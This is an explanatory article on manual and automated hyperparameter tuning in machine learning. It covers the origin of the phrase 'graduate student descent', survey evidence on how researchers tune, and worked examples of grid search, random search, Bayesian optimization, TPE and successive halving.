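# Hand-tuning and automated hyperparameter search in machine learning research

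## What hyperparameters are and where the phrase "graduate student descent" comes from

A hyperparameter is a setting of a machine learning model that is chosen before training rather than learned during it, such as the step size of the training algorithm or the number of layers in a neural network. Good values differ between models and datasets, and researchers can seldom derive them from theory, so they train the same model repeatedly with different settings and compare the scores. In hand-tuning, a person looks at the earlier results and picks what to try next, while in automated search a specified algorithm makes that choice. Researchers jokingly call hand-tuning "graduate student descent".

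In *Making a Science of Model Search*, Bergstra, Yamins and Cox object that computer vision researchers often present tuning as incidental to an algorithm, even though the right settings frequently decide whether a method reaches its full potential. If so, a published score depends on both the method and its settings, and a reader who wants to know what the method contributed also has to ask how the researchers chose the settings.

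### Training inside tuning

*Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small image classifier from the example code of Keras, a software library for building neural networks. It identifies the digit in a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten numerals. The network has an input for each of the 784 pixels, two hidden layers of 512 units each, and ten outputs, one per digit. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The network has 669,706 weights, counting the offsets.

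Nobody picks those by hand. They start out random, and gradient descent improves them: it works out how the network's error on the training images would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Thousands of such steps carry the weights downhill, like the hiker in *Gradient Descent*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, who has to find a way off a mountain after dark while seeing only the ground underfoot. One step, written out, is

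w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for all the weights, L is the loss (the measure of error), ∇L is the gradient (the slope of L with respect to every weight), and η is the learning rate, which scales the step.

Researchers worry about the learning rate, η, more than any other hyperparameter, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is w²/2. The slope is w, so each step multiplies w by (1 − η). With η = 0.1, w shrinks by a tenth at each step and slowly approaches its best value, zero. With η = 1, it reaches zero in one step. With η = 2.5, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w alternates in sign while growing in size, and training fails. Training can't correct a bad η because the update formula uses η but never changes it.

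The same goes for the number of layers and the number of units in each. These also determine how many weights there are to train. The digit network has 407,050 weights with one hidden layer.

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes training and hyperparameter search as two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model, which means learning its weights. The outer loop searches for the hyperparameters whose trained model will do best on new examples from the same source as the training data. The outer loop takes more computation because each setting it tries requires a complete run of the inner loop.

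Suppose a researcher is willing to vary five hyperparameters of the digit classifier:

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each training step | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 |
| Hidden layers | Depth of the network | 1, 2, 3 |
| Units per layer | Width of the network | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 |
| Activation function | What each hidden unit does to its sum | ReLU (negative sums become zero), tanh (sums squeezed between −1 and 1) |
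| Dropout | Share of hidden units switched off at random in each training step | 0, 0.2, 0.5 |

The table shows a search space, which consists of the hyperparameters that may vary and the values each may take. Choosing one value from each row gives a configuration, and this space has 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 360 of them. A trial trains a model with one configuration and measures its score. At two minutes per trial, the researcher could try every configuration in twelve hours. Adding a sixth hyperparameter with four possible values would increase that to two days, and adding a seventh with four values would increase it to eight days.

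Trying all 360 configurations is manageable for a network this small, but if a single run took a day, it would take almost a year. Researchers therefore work within a tuning budget, a limit on the number of trials or the computing time, which is usually far too small to try every configuration. A budget of forty trials would cover one in nine of the configurations here.

Two trials with the same configuration can still give different scores because the starting weights, the order of the images and, with dropout, the units switched off are random. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, since a random number generator that starts from the same seed produces the same sequence every time.

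Researchers mostly tune hyperparameters to compare methods. Suppose someone invents a new activation function and wants to show that it beats ReLU, the existing method used as the baseline. The ReLU network has hyperparameters too, and a learning rate that suits the new function may not suit ReLU.

### Three sets of data

Scores on the training images are a poor guide for the outer loop, because a network with 670,000 weights can memorise much of what it has seen. Researchers therefore commonly set aside 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images as a validation set. The inner loop trains on the remaining 50,000, and the outer loop compares configurations by their validation scores. *Hyperparameter Optimization*, a chapter of Bharath Ramsundar and Reza Zadeh's 2018 O'Reilly textbook, gives the standard last step, which is to evaluate the winning configuration on the separate test set of 10,000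 images to gauge how good the model really is.

A third set, the test set, is needed because the winner of forty trials came out on top partly by happening to suit those particular 10,000 validation images, so its validation score overstates how good it is. A human searcher can make this worse. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that studying each result before choosing the next trial may speed up the search but also risks unintentionally exploiting patterns peculiar to the validation data. The test set avoids the problem only as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. The strict rule is to use it once, at the very end, though Silver (2026) says in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* that almost no one follows it.

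### Where tuning begins and who does the last of it

The line between training and hyperparameter tuning is partly a convention. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) counts any computation that belongs to the gradient method as training and anything beyond that as hyperparameter tuning, which makes choosing a model to train a special case of tuning. It also reserves the term "hyperparameter tuning" for automated procedures, while many researchers use "tuning" for both manual and automated work.

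Automated search also depends on a person, because the search algorithm has settings of its own. Grid search tries every combination of values on a grid, and somebody has to choose the grid's spacing. For random search, somebody has to choose the distributions from which values are drawn. Cooper and colleagues call these settings hyper-hyperparameters. Another algorithm could tune them, but it would have its own settings, and *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* concludes that people must always do the highest level of tuning manually.

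This argument is a little weak logically, because it counts a default that nobody ever touched as a manual choice. The point is stronger in practice, because a person wrote the table above and an algorithm confined to it will never try a learning rate of 0.03.

### Who made the joke

"Graduate student descent" is a pun on gradient descent, in which an algorithm computes a slope and steps downhill. The student instead looks at the last score, changes a hyperparameter and trains the model again. The student has no gradient to show which direction to move or how far, and every step requires a training run.

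Wiktionary attributes the phrase "graduate student descent" to David McAllester, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The evidence is second-hand and comes from two people. Nicolas Pinto quoted "This is graduate student descent" and attributed it to McAllester in slides dated 16 December 2011 for a talk on machine learning and high-performance computing. In April 2015, Tim Vieira wrote on Twitter that he got "Graduate Descent" from McAllester in 2011. Vieira also has a blog called Graduate Descent.

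The earliest written use found so far is a tweet from 6 April 2011, eight months before Pinto's slides, in which the engineer Kat Scott called "Graduate Student Descent" the phrase of the day and defined it as "Optimization through graduate student tweaking." Scott gave no source. Calling it the "phrase of the day" suggests that Scott had just heard it, perhaps as a joke already in circulation, but Scott may equally have made it up that morning. No first-hand account from McAllester has surfaced. The attribution to him is plausible because two people name him and give the same year, but someone else may have used the phrase first, and the pun is easy enough that several people could have thought of it independently.

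In 2021 Mark Saroufim, an engineer working on the machine learning library PyTorch, told the podcast Software Engineering Daily that he had coined the term "graduate student descent" in his essay *Machine Learning: The Great Stagnation*. The phrase was ten years old by then and had already appeared in a textbook, Ramsundar and Zadeh's *TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (O'Reilly). The book's table of contents lists "Graduate Student Descent" as a section between "Setting Up a Baseline" and "Grid Search", apparently as an ordinary technique.

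### Choosing numbers, redesigning networks, delegating the work

People use the phrase "graduate student descent" for different activities, often for choosing values for settings such as the learning rate. Yang and Shami (2020), in *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, treat grad student descent, "babysitting" and trial and error as names for one method. In this method, a student builds a model, tries hyperparameter values based on experience, guesswork or earlier results, and repeats until satisfied or out of time, often because of a deadline.

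Others use the phrase to mean redesigning the network itself. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* uses it for trying different network set-ups by trial and error, and then does this with the digit classifier. The network with two layers of 512 units and ReLU "didn't perform very well", so the next attempt used tanh, a step the paper calls "classic manual search".

Swapping one activation function for another is still close to adjusting a single setting, but larger redesigns are harder to write down. *DeepArchitect* (2017) contrasts simple numeric hyperparameters, which existing tools could already search, with architectures, which those tools could handle only after an expert had reduced the possible designs to a list of numbers. Someone redesigning a network by hand doesn't need such a list. If a student working on the digit classifier decides to add a shortcut connection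 around the second layer, the table has no row for it. The student has enlarged the search space during the search, and afterwards even the student may find it hard to say how large it was.

Saroufim used the phrase to refer to the labour involved. A lab head with many students can have them all run experiments at once, and only one experiment has to work. In his essay, as quoted in Changelog's *Machine Learning*, he calls the method parallelizable over "as many graduate students or employees your lab has" and a safer route to publication or promotion than an uncertain project. Ramsundar and Zadeh explain the name similarly but more kindly. In a passage from the Korean edition of their book, reproduced in freshrimpsushi's blog post *Graduate Student Descent Method*, they recall that machine learning was until recently a mostly academic field, where a dependable way to develop an algorithm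 was to describe the idea to a new graduate student and leave the details to them. They regard this as an instructive rite of passage, because people develop a feeling for good designs only by remembering many settings that worked and many that failed.

In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) define graduate student descent in a way that covers all of these uses, as an optimization scheme that assigns several graduate students to search for a model's architecture or hyperparameters, usually by trial and error. They also see it as a source of HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known.

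Delegation and hand-tuning can each occur without the other, since ten students could each run an automated search and a professor could tune by hand alone. Delegation makes the tuning budget harder to count. If ten students each run forty trials on variations of one idea, and the student whose variation worked writes the paper, that student can truthfully report forty trials even though the lab ran four hundred.

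## How researchers tune by hand and why they continue to

Researchers who tune by hand usually start with a library's defaults or the settings of a similar published model, then choose each later trial based on what they saw in earlier ones. In *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures* (2012), Yoshua Bengio collected rules of thumb for tuning, which he describes as habits developed over years of practice. He warns that many of them have not been formally validated and that research groups disagree about how to train networks.

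### A session with the digit classifier

A researcher with forty trials to search the digit classifier's 360 possible configurations might begin with two hidden layers of 512 units, ReLU, no dropout and a learning rate of 0.01. Bengio gives 0.01 as a default that typically works for standard multi-layer networks, but calls it foolish to rely on that alone. He says that a researcher with time to tune only one hyperparameter should tune the learning rate.

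One way to set the learning rate by hand is to start with a value that is too high. If the loss grows, the researcher divides the learning rate by three and trains again, until the loss stops growing. This works because the best learning rate is usually within a factor of two of the largest one that doesn't make training diverge.

In the earlier model with a single weight, each step multiplies w by (1 − η), so training diverges for any η above 2, and the best value is 1, half of that limit. If the researcher starts at η = 10, each step multiplies w by −9, and training fails. The next value, 3.33, multiplies w by −2.33 and fails too. The third, 1.11, multiplies w by −0.11, which brings it close to zero within a few steps. The rule is only approximate for a real network, which has many weights, because a step size that suits one weight may be too large for another. The failed runs use little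 compute because the researcher can see the loss exploding and stop them straight away.

For the runs that survive, the researcher plots the training loss and the validation loss as training goes on. When the error is too high, Bengio's first question is whether the network is failing to fit the training data or fitting it too closely. For the digit classifier, the curves suggest different changes:

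| What the curves look like | Likely trouble | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss grows | Learning rate too large | Divide it by three |
| Both losses level off while still high | Badly chosen learning rate, too small a network, or a bug | Another learning rate, more units, a check of the code |
| Training loss near zero, validation loss much higher | Overfitting: the network has memorised the training images | More dropout, shorter training, more data |

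Suppose the curves match the last row. The researcher guesses that the network is memorising images and raises dropout from 0 to 0.2, changing nothing else. If the validation score improves, the researcher keeps dropout at 0.2 when trying the next change; otherwise, they return it to 0.

Bengio recommends a form of coordinate descent to anyone with a single computer. The researcher changes one hyperparameter at a time, always starting from the best configuration so far, and returns often to sensitive ones such as the learning rate. This saves many trials. Testing every alternative value of all five hyperparameters once takes twelve trials after the initial one, so forty trials are enough for three full rounds.

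Changing one setting at a time can fail because hyperparameters interact. Suppose a researcher's best network so far has 512 units per layer and a learning rate of 0.01, but the best possible combination is 1,024 units and a learning rate of 0.003. Either change alone might make the score worse, in which case the researcher would reject both and never try them together. A researcher who suspects that the two settings are linked can change both at once, but if the score improves, it is harder to tell why.

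Bengio has further advice on which values to try:

- Space the values by ratio. Learning rates of 0.01 and 0.011 will probably give much the same result, while 0.001 and 0.002 may not, although the difference between them is the same.
- Make large changes first. Fine adjustments are pointless until at least one configuration works reasonably well.
- If the best value is at the edge of the range, look beyond the edge. When 0.01 wins and is the largest learning rate in the search space, a person can simply try 0.03.
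- Don't settle for three values of a numerical setting, even if the middle one wins, because scores are noisy. By this standard the classifier's three dropout values are too few.

The length of training is also a hyperparameter, but it needs no separate trials. In early stopping, the program measures the validation error at intervals and keeps the weights from the lowest point. It ends the run if no new low appears within a set number of training examples, which Bengio calls the patience. One tutorial he cites starts with a patience of 10,000 examples and extends it after each new low. Early stopping also makes width easier to choose, since a network with too many units does little harm beyond the extra computation. However, it hides how badly such a network would have overfitted, so Bengio suggests turning it off when studying the effect of a single hyperparameter.

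"Keep what helps" is a hard rule to follow because the score also depends on the random seed. Bengio considers the seed's effect small enough to ignore for most of the search, and suggests rerunning a few of the best configurations with five to ten seeds at the end. Ignoring the seed is reasonable when a change makes a large difference, but if raising dropout improves accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point in one run, the researcher can't tell whether the dropout or the seed was responsible.

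### Bengio's advice to researchers who are good at it

Bengio thinks people can get very good at this kind of search, and that their involvement helps catch bugs. One of his checks is to train on a very small set of examples, which a working network should be able to memorise. If the digit classifier can't fit fifty images, the code probably has a bug that changing the learning rate won't fix. A search algorithm that receives only the final scores would record a poor result and go on to the next configuration.

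Even so, he asks researchers to aim for procedures in which people make decisions only at the start, so that the work is easier to reproduce. Researchers can report the range of learning rates an algorithm searched more easily than they can explain why someone halved the width of the network after looking at a curve.

It is difficult to fix bugs during a search and also keep human decisions out of it, since the person who steps in to fix a bug is also making a decision about the search. One option would be to tune by hand until the code works, then settle on a fixed search space and let an algorithm produce the results for the paper. The researcher would still choose that search space based on the earlier trials. According to Bengio, practitioners tend to run a series of grid searches and adjust the ranges after each one, so they still make decisions partway through.

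More than a decade later, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe much the same mixture in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* They write that the predominant approach in deep learning combines "idiosyncratic human judgment" with semi-automated search. Researchers try settings by intuition, sweep over a few hyperparameters they have chosen, or run a search algorithm, and often combine these methods.

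Kasimbeg and colleagues have less confidence in human tuners than Bengio does, and see no reason why typical researchers should be particularly good at choosing hyperparameters. The two views are compatible, because Bengio describes how good people can become at tuning, while Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the average researcher. Neither work measured anyone's skill, although other researchers have done so in an experiment.

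### How many researchers tune by hand

Published papers are a poor source on how and why researchers tune by hand, because many don't mention tuning. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Machine Learning Models* (2024) examined 64 papers related to machine learning in leading political science journals and found that 49 gave no information about how the authors had tuned their models.

For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) sent a short questionnaire to researchers with papers at these two leading machine learning conferences. They received answers from 35.6% at NeurIPS and 48.6% at ICLR. The vast majority of papers with experiments involved some tuning. Almost half of those used hand-tuning, and most of the rest used grid search. Researchers typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained the model fewer than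 fifty times while doing so.

Fifty trials can cover a small grid, such as the 27 configurations of three hyperparameters with three values each. Bengio gives an example with five hyperparameters and six values each, which makes 7,776 configurations. Many of these authors must therefore have tried only a small fraction of the possible configurations, whether a person or an algorithm chose which to try.

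The survey is the best count available, but more than half of the authors didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually careful about their experiments or unusually interested in tuning. It also covers only work from 2019 and early 2020. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for machine learning conferences in 2025 or 2026.

The more recent evidence is narrower or less direct. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviewed 99 studies that use neural networks to predict how well software will perform under different settings, and found that 63 had tuned by hand and 25 had used grid search. That share of hand-tuning is higher than at the conferences, but it comes from one specialised field whose researchers mostly use neural networks as a tool. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) asserts, without figures,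 that the vast majority of practitioners rely on grid search, which doesn't fit well with either count. Hand-tuning was certainly common around 2020 and probably still is, but its present share is unknown.

### Why they don't hand the job to an algorithm

Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, asked its own researchers why they avoided automated tuning tools. *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* reports three main concerns: they found the tools too complicated to be worth the trouble, believed they could do better by hand, and lacked the computing power for an automated search. Mila doesn't say how many people it asked, and it was promoting Oríon, a tuning tool it was developing with IBM. The reasons are plausible, but the report doesn't show how common each one is.

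Mila partly agrees with the researchers. It says hand-tuning is efficient when the budget is small, because people can use what they learned from tuning similar models on similar tasks, whereas a standard search algorithm starts from scratch. It doesn't recommend hand-tuning for getting a model's best performance, or for measuring a baseline reliably, since doing so by hand could mean spending days tuning somebody else's method.

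*Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Kannengießer, Hasebrook et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of these motives. It draws on interviews with 20 people who build machine learning models, 14 in universities and 6 in industry, and a later online survey of 49 others. Hand-tuning was the most widely used method in the survey, and academics relied on it more than people in industry did.

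The interviews produced six goals that people have when they tune, and the survey measured how many participants shared each of them:

| Goal | Survey participants who pursued it |
|---|---|
| Improve the model's performance | More than 95% |
| Reduce the computation needed | 75% |
| Reduce their own effort | 75% |
| Understand the model better | 67% |
| Satisfy requirements, such as those of clients or ethics commissions | 63% |
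| Meet the expectations of an audience, such as readers in their field | 53% |

Understanding was the only goal that participants associated much more strongly with hand-tuning than with automated methods. Interviewees said that they form a hypothesis about what a hyperparameter does, change it and see at once whether they were right. One interviewee entering a new area wanted to "understand step by step what is working and what is not". Another tuned by hand partly because they had altered a standard architecture so heavily that nobody on the project knew what problems to expect.

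Changing one setting at a time makes it easier to see what each setting does. If only dropout has changed between two runs, the difference in their scores is due to dropout and chance. Random search changes every setting between trials, so the effect of any one of them is harder to see. Bengio makes a similar point in favour of grid search, which lets a researcher look at one hyperparameter while the others stay fixed.

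Participants rated hand-tuning as very helpful for understanding a model, which Kannengießer and colleagues define as being able to predict how it will behave when its hyperparameters change. But the study didn't test whether participants could make such predictions, so it's unclear whether they had gained that understanding. They do seem to have been candid about the method's weaknesses. They considered it ineffective for reducing their own effort, and they reported less success in saving computation with it than with Bayesian optimization, a kind of automated search that uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose the next trial. They saw no notable difference between methods for improving performance.

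Three of the scientists interviewed said they had tuned by hand to reduce the number of trials, because they could predict what a change would do. Those who thought they understood their models well generally expected to find good settings without an extensive search. Mila found the same belief among its researchers, but Kannengießer and colleagues know of no evidence that hand-tuning beats the more advanced automated methods.

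Other reasons had little to do with the model. One interviewee complained about the extra code and scripts needed to run a search on a computing cluster, and some preferred whatever tool was already installed, regardless of how good its results were. Another interviewee, who worked in industry, was uncomfortable choosing among so many advanced methods and went back to tuning by hand.

Colleagues and readers also influenced the choice of method. Interviewees tended to use whatever method was customary in their lab, which was hand-tuning in one research group and Bayesian optimization in another. One academic expected Bayesian optimization to give a better model but tuned by hand because people in the field didn't value extensive searches. Two others chose grid search because they would have had to explain Bayesian optimization in their papers. Another academic tuned by hand to avoid arguing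 with colleagues over shared computers. However, the interviewees who relied mainly on published recommendations all chose Bayesian optimization.

Survey participants rated these social factors as less relevant than the size of the search space, the available computing power or the usability of the tools. People may underestimate such influences, though, and it is easier to report a lack of computing power than to say that one follows the lab's habits.

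### What the tuner knows, and who the tuner is

Hand-tuning depends on knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Many of the interviewees said they made decisions largely unconsciously, such as which hyperparameters to tune and over what ranges. Kannengießer and colleagues note that records may show which values a person tried but usually not why. A later reader might see that dropout went from 0 to 0.2 without knowing that a gap between two curves prompted the change.

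Most interviewees nevertheless followed similar procedures, and Kannengießer and colleagues take this as a sign of good practices that someone could identify and build into software. That may be right, but the evidence that the procedures work is the interviewees' reports of success. The procedures could also be similar because the interviewees picked up the same bad habits from the same papers and colleagues.

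Automated search also depends on this knowledge, because somebody has to choose the search space, and Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that researchers draw on intuition to choose it. An experienced researcher might set the learning rate range from 0.001 to 0.1, while a newcomer using the same software might set a range that contains no good value.

The joke is that graduate students do the tuning, and a little evidence supports it. Twelve of the 20 people Kannengießer and colleagues interviewed were doctoral students, most of them close to finishing. But the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and research projects, so the figure is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The study does show that these students were deciding how to tune, not just running a professor's list of trials.

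There is even less evidence about who gets credit for tuning. No study seems to have traced who ran the trials behind a set of papers and whether they were named as authors. Bouthillier and Varoquaux surveyed only authors, so their questionnaire would not have reached a student who tuned a model but was left off the paper.

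## How automated search works

Other researchers can repeat an automated search if they have its algorithm, search space and random seed. The simplest algorithms, grid search and random search, don't use the results of earlier trials. Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration, and successive halving uses them to stop weak runs early. *New Frontiers of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Sharma, Balcan and White, 2025), a tutorial for the NeurIPS conference, treats grid and random search as baselines and lists Bayesian optimization and the family that includes successive halving as the major techniques in practice.

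### Grid search

Since grid search tries every combination of the listed values, the number of trials for K hyperparameters with n₁, n₂, …, n_K values is

n₁ × n₂ × … × n_K

With a budget of forty trials, a grid search over the digit classifier's five hyperparameters can try only two values of each, because two values take 2⁵ = 32 trials and three would take 3⁵ = 243. A researcher might therefore test learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and never find out that 0.003 was better than both.

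Grid search works well for one or two hyperparameters. It is easy to program and to describe in a paper, and the trials can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. But it is awkward to stop early or extend. Halfway through a 32-trial grid, a program that runs the trials in order may not have tried a second learning rate.

### Random search

In random search, each trial draws a value for every hyperparameter from a distribution the researcher has set. For a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01, the program might draw an exponent uniformly between −4 and −2. An exponent of −2.6 gives a learning rate of 10^−2.6, or about 0.0025.

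Suppose a researcher has 25 trials to tune the learning rate and dropout, but only the learning rate affects the score. A five-by-five grid tests five learning rates, each 3.2 times the last, and repeats each one with five dropout values. Random search tests 25 learning rates, which are a factor of about 1.2 apart on average. Graduate Descent's *Rant against grid search* makes the same point with the function −x², whose value doesn't depend on the second input, y. A ten-by-ten grid tests only ten values of x in 100 evaluations, while 100 random points test 100.

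Random search tests more distinct values than a grid only if the researcher gives the program a range to draw from. If the search space lists five learning rates, 25 random trials can test at most five, no more than a grid would.

The standard evidence for random search is Bergstra and Bengio's *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012). They tuned seven hyperparameters of a small neural network on eight image datasets and compared their results with those of an earlier study that used grids of about 100 trials. The best of eight random trials matched or beat the grid's result. They then fitted a statistical model to the scores to estimate how much each hyperparameter mattered, and found that only one to four of the seven had much effect on any one dataset.

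The important hyperparameters varied by dataset, so a researcher would have had to know which ones mattered on each to design an efficient grid. The learning rate was always important, while the number of hidden units mattered for telling tall rectangles from wide ones, and a penalty on large weights mattered for rotated digits. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 trials, and those four might not be the ones that matter on the next dataset.

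Bergstra and Bengio also tried a larger search space that included ways of preprocessing the images. Many of these hurt performance, and random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently. But with 64 or more trials, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space.

To work out how many random trials are enough, take the best 5% of the search space as the target. One trial misses it with probability 0.95. The draws are independent, so n trials all miss with probability 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that at least one of them hits the target is

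1 − 0.95ⁿ

In random search, the probability that at least one of n independent trials lands in the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95^n. This is 87% for 40 trials and just over 95% for 59. It doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters. For the best 1% of the space, the formula becomes 1 − 0.99^n, and a 95% chance takes 299 trials.

The guarantee is limited because a configuration in the best 5% would beat 95% of random draws but may still score far below the best possible. If every learning rate in the range is too high, even the best 5% of configurations will produce bad networks. If the really good configurations fill only a thousandth of the space, 59 trials have a 6% chance of finding one. The 95% guarantee also covers only the chance of training a configuration from the best 5%. Validation scores are noisy, so the researcher may choose a different one.

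The number of hyperparameters does matter if each one shrinks the target. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* gives an example in which a configuration succeeds only if every important hyperparameter falls in the better half of its range. With three important hyperparameters, the target is 1/8 of the space, and 23 trials give a 95% chance of success. With ten, the target is 1/1,024 of the space, and the same chance requires more than 3,000 trials. Unimportant hyperparameters don't increase the number of trials needed.

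Random draws also leave gaps. If a search space with two hyperparameters is divided into quarters, a two-by-two grid puts one trial in each, but four random draws do so only 3 times in 32. Quasi-random methods such as Sobol sequences spread the points more evenly without lining them up in a grid. In a simulation by Bergstra and Bengio, a Sobol sequence found the target a few percentage points more often than random draws did.

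### Bayesian optimization

Someone tuning by hand would notice after a few trials that high learning rates keep failing, but random search goes on drawing them. Bayesian optimization learns from such failures by means of a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of a configuration without training it. The search repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Fit the surrogate to the scores of all finished trials.
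2. Use it to predict the scores of many untried configurations, with an uncertainty for each.
3. Pick the configuration that looks most worth trying.
4. Train the model with that configuration and add the score to the record.

The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations get similar scores. Before any trial, it predicts the same error m for every configuration, with an uncertainty s. Suppose one trial has finished with error y. For a new configuration whose score has correlation ρ with the score of that trial, the prediction μ and its uncertainty σ are

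μ = m + ρ(y − m)

σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

If the new configuration is very similar to the one already tried, the correlation ρ is close to 1, and the surrogate predicts almost the same error with little uncertainty. If the two are very different, ρ is close to 0, and the finished trial hardly changes the prediction. With more finished trials, the same calculation uses matrices of correlations.

The search still needs a rule for picking the next trial. Always picking the lowest predicted error tends to keep it near the best configuration so far, while always picking the greatest uncertainty wastes trials on hopeless regions. The usual compromise is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the lowest error so far, y\*, where a result that fails to beat it counts as zero:

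EI(x) = E[max(y\* − f(x), 0)]

Here x is a configuration and f(x) its unknown error. When the surrogate's prediction follows a normal distribution, this equals

EI(x) = (y\* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (y\* − μ)/σ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The left-hand term rewards a low predicted error and the right-hand term rewards uncertainty.

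For the digit classifier, suppose the surrogate starts from a predicted error of 3% with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point. A trial with a learning rate of 0.001 then gives an error of 2%. The surrogate might rate three further learning rates like this:

| Learning rate | Correlation with the finished trial | Predicted error | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 0.99 | 2.01% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
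| 0.003 | 0.6 | 2.4% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The search tries 0.003 next, although 0.0012 has a lower predicted error. At 0.0012 the network will almost certainly do about as well as before, so there is little to gain. At 0.003 it will probably do worse, but it has a fair chance of doing much better. If the error turns out to be 2.6%, the surrogate will predict higher errors for similar learning rates, and the search may try a rate below 0.001 next.

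The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* describes them as impractical beyond a few thousand trials. They are also hard to apply to choices with no natural order, such as ReLU or tanh, and to hyperparameters that exist only in some configurations, such as the width of a third layer when a network may have only two.

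### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, a surrogate that handles such search spaces better. A Gaussian process predicts a score from a configuration, whereas TPE models which configurations tend to go with good scores.

It sorts the finished trials by error and puts the best share, γ, in one group and the rest in another. It then fits a probability density to each group: ℓ(x) describes where the good configurations lie, and g(x) describes where the others lie. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a new configuration x belongs in the good group is

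γℓ(x) / [γℓ(x) + (1 − γ)g(x)]

TPE uses the same density ℓ for every trial in the good group, however good its score. The expected improvement, measured from the error that separates the groups, is therefore proportional to this chance. Dividing the top and bottom by ℓ(x) gives

EI(x) ∝ 1 / [γ + (1 − γ)g(x)/ℓ(x)]

so the best candidate is the one with the highest ratio ℓ(x)/g(x).

After forty trials of the digit classifier with γ = 0.15, the six best trials form the good group and the other 34 form the rest. For dropout, TPE adds one to each count so that a value with no successes yet still has some chance of being selected.

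| Dropout | Good trials | Other trials | ℓ | g | Ratio ℓ/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 15/37 = 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 9/37 = 0.24 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 13/37 = 0.35 | 0.63 |

TPE is now more likely to choose a dropout of 0.2. For a continuous hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, it places a small bell curve over each value in a group and adds the curves together. At each step, Bergstra and colleagues' program drew 100 candidates from ℓ and trained a model with the one that had the highest ratio.

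The "tree" in TPE's name refers to the way some hyperparameters depend on others. TPE draws the number of layers first, then chooses widths only for the layers that exist. The original version fits a separate density to each hyperparameter, so it can miss interactions. If 1,024 units work only with a learning rate of 0.003, the two densities may favor both values without capturing the dependence between them. Later versions fit one joint density to capture such interactions.

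Bergstra and colleagues compared the methods on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, with up to 32 hyperparameters. The task was to recognise rotated digits against photographic backgrounds. Within 200 trials, random search found a network with a test error of 50.5%, compared with 47.1% for the Gaussian process method and 44.6% for TPE. These gains over random search are sizeable, but the researchers ran each method only once on the dataset, so some of the difference could be luck in the search.

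A later test on many more datasets was less favourable. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk looking back at their work, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) describe running TPE, another Bayesian method, SMAC, and random search on 117 datasets. The Bayesian methods beat random search but lost to random search at twice the speed. They would still save some trials for a researcher with one computer, but a researcher with two could do better by running random search on both, since random trials don't have to wait for each other. Jamieson and Talwalkar helped invent a competing method, Hyperband, and they compared average ranks, which don't show how large the differences in error were.

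### Successive halving

All the methods so far train every configuration to the end. But bad configurations often look bad early, and a person watching the loss curve would stop them. Successive halving automates this by training many configurations briefly, keeping the best, training those for longer, and repeating. The original version keeps half of the configurations each time, but keeping a third is common.

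*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) gives a schedule for 81 randomly drawn configurations. The schedule measures training in epochs, or full passes through the training data.

| Round | Configurations in training | Total epochs per configuration | Cost if runs start again each round | Cost if runs continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
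| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 configurations for 81 epochs each would take 6,561 epochs. Successive halving takes 405, about a sixteenth as many, or 297 if the program saves each network and continues from where it stopped. With 405 epochs, random search could train five configurations in full.

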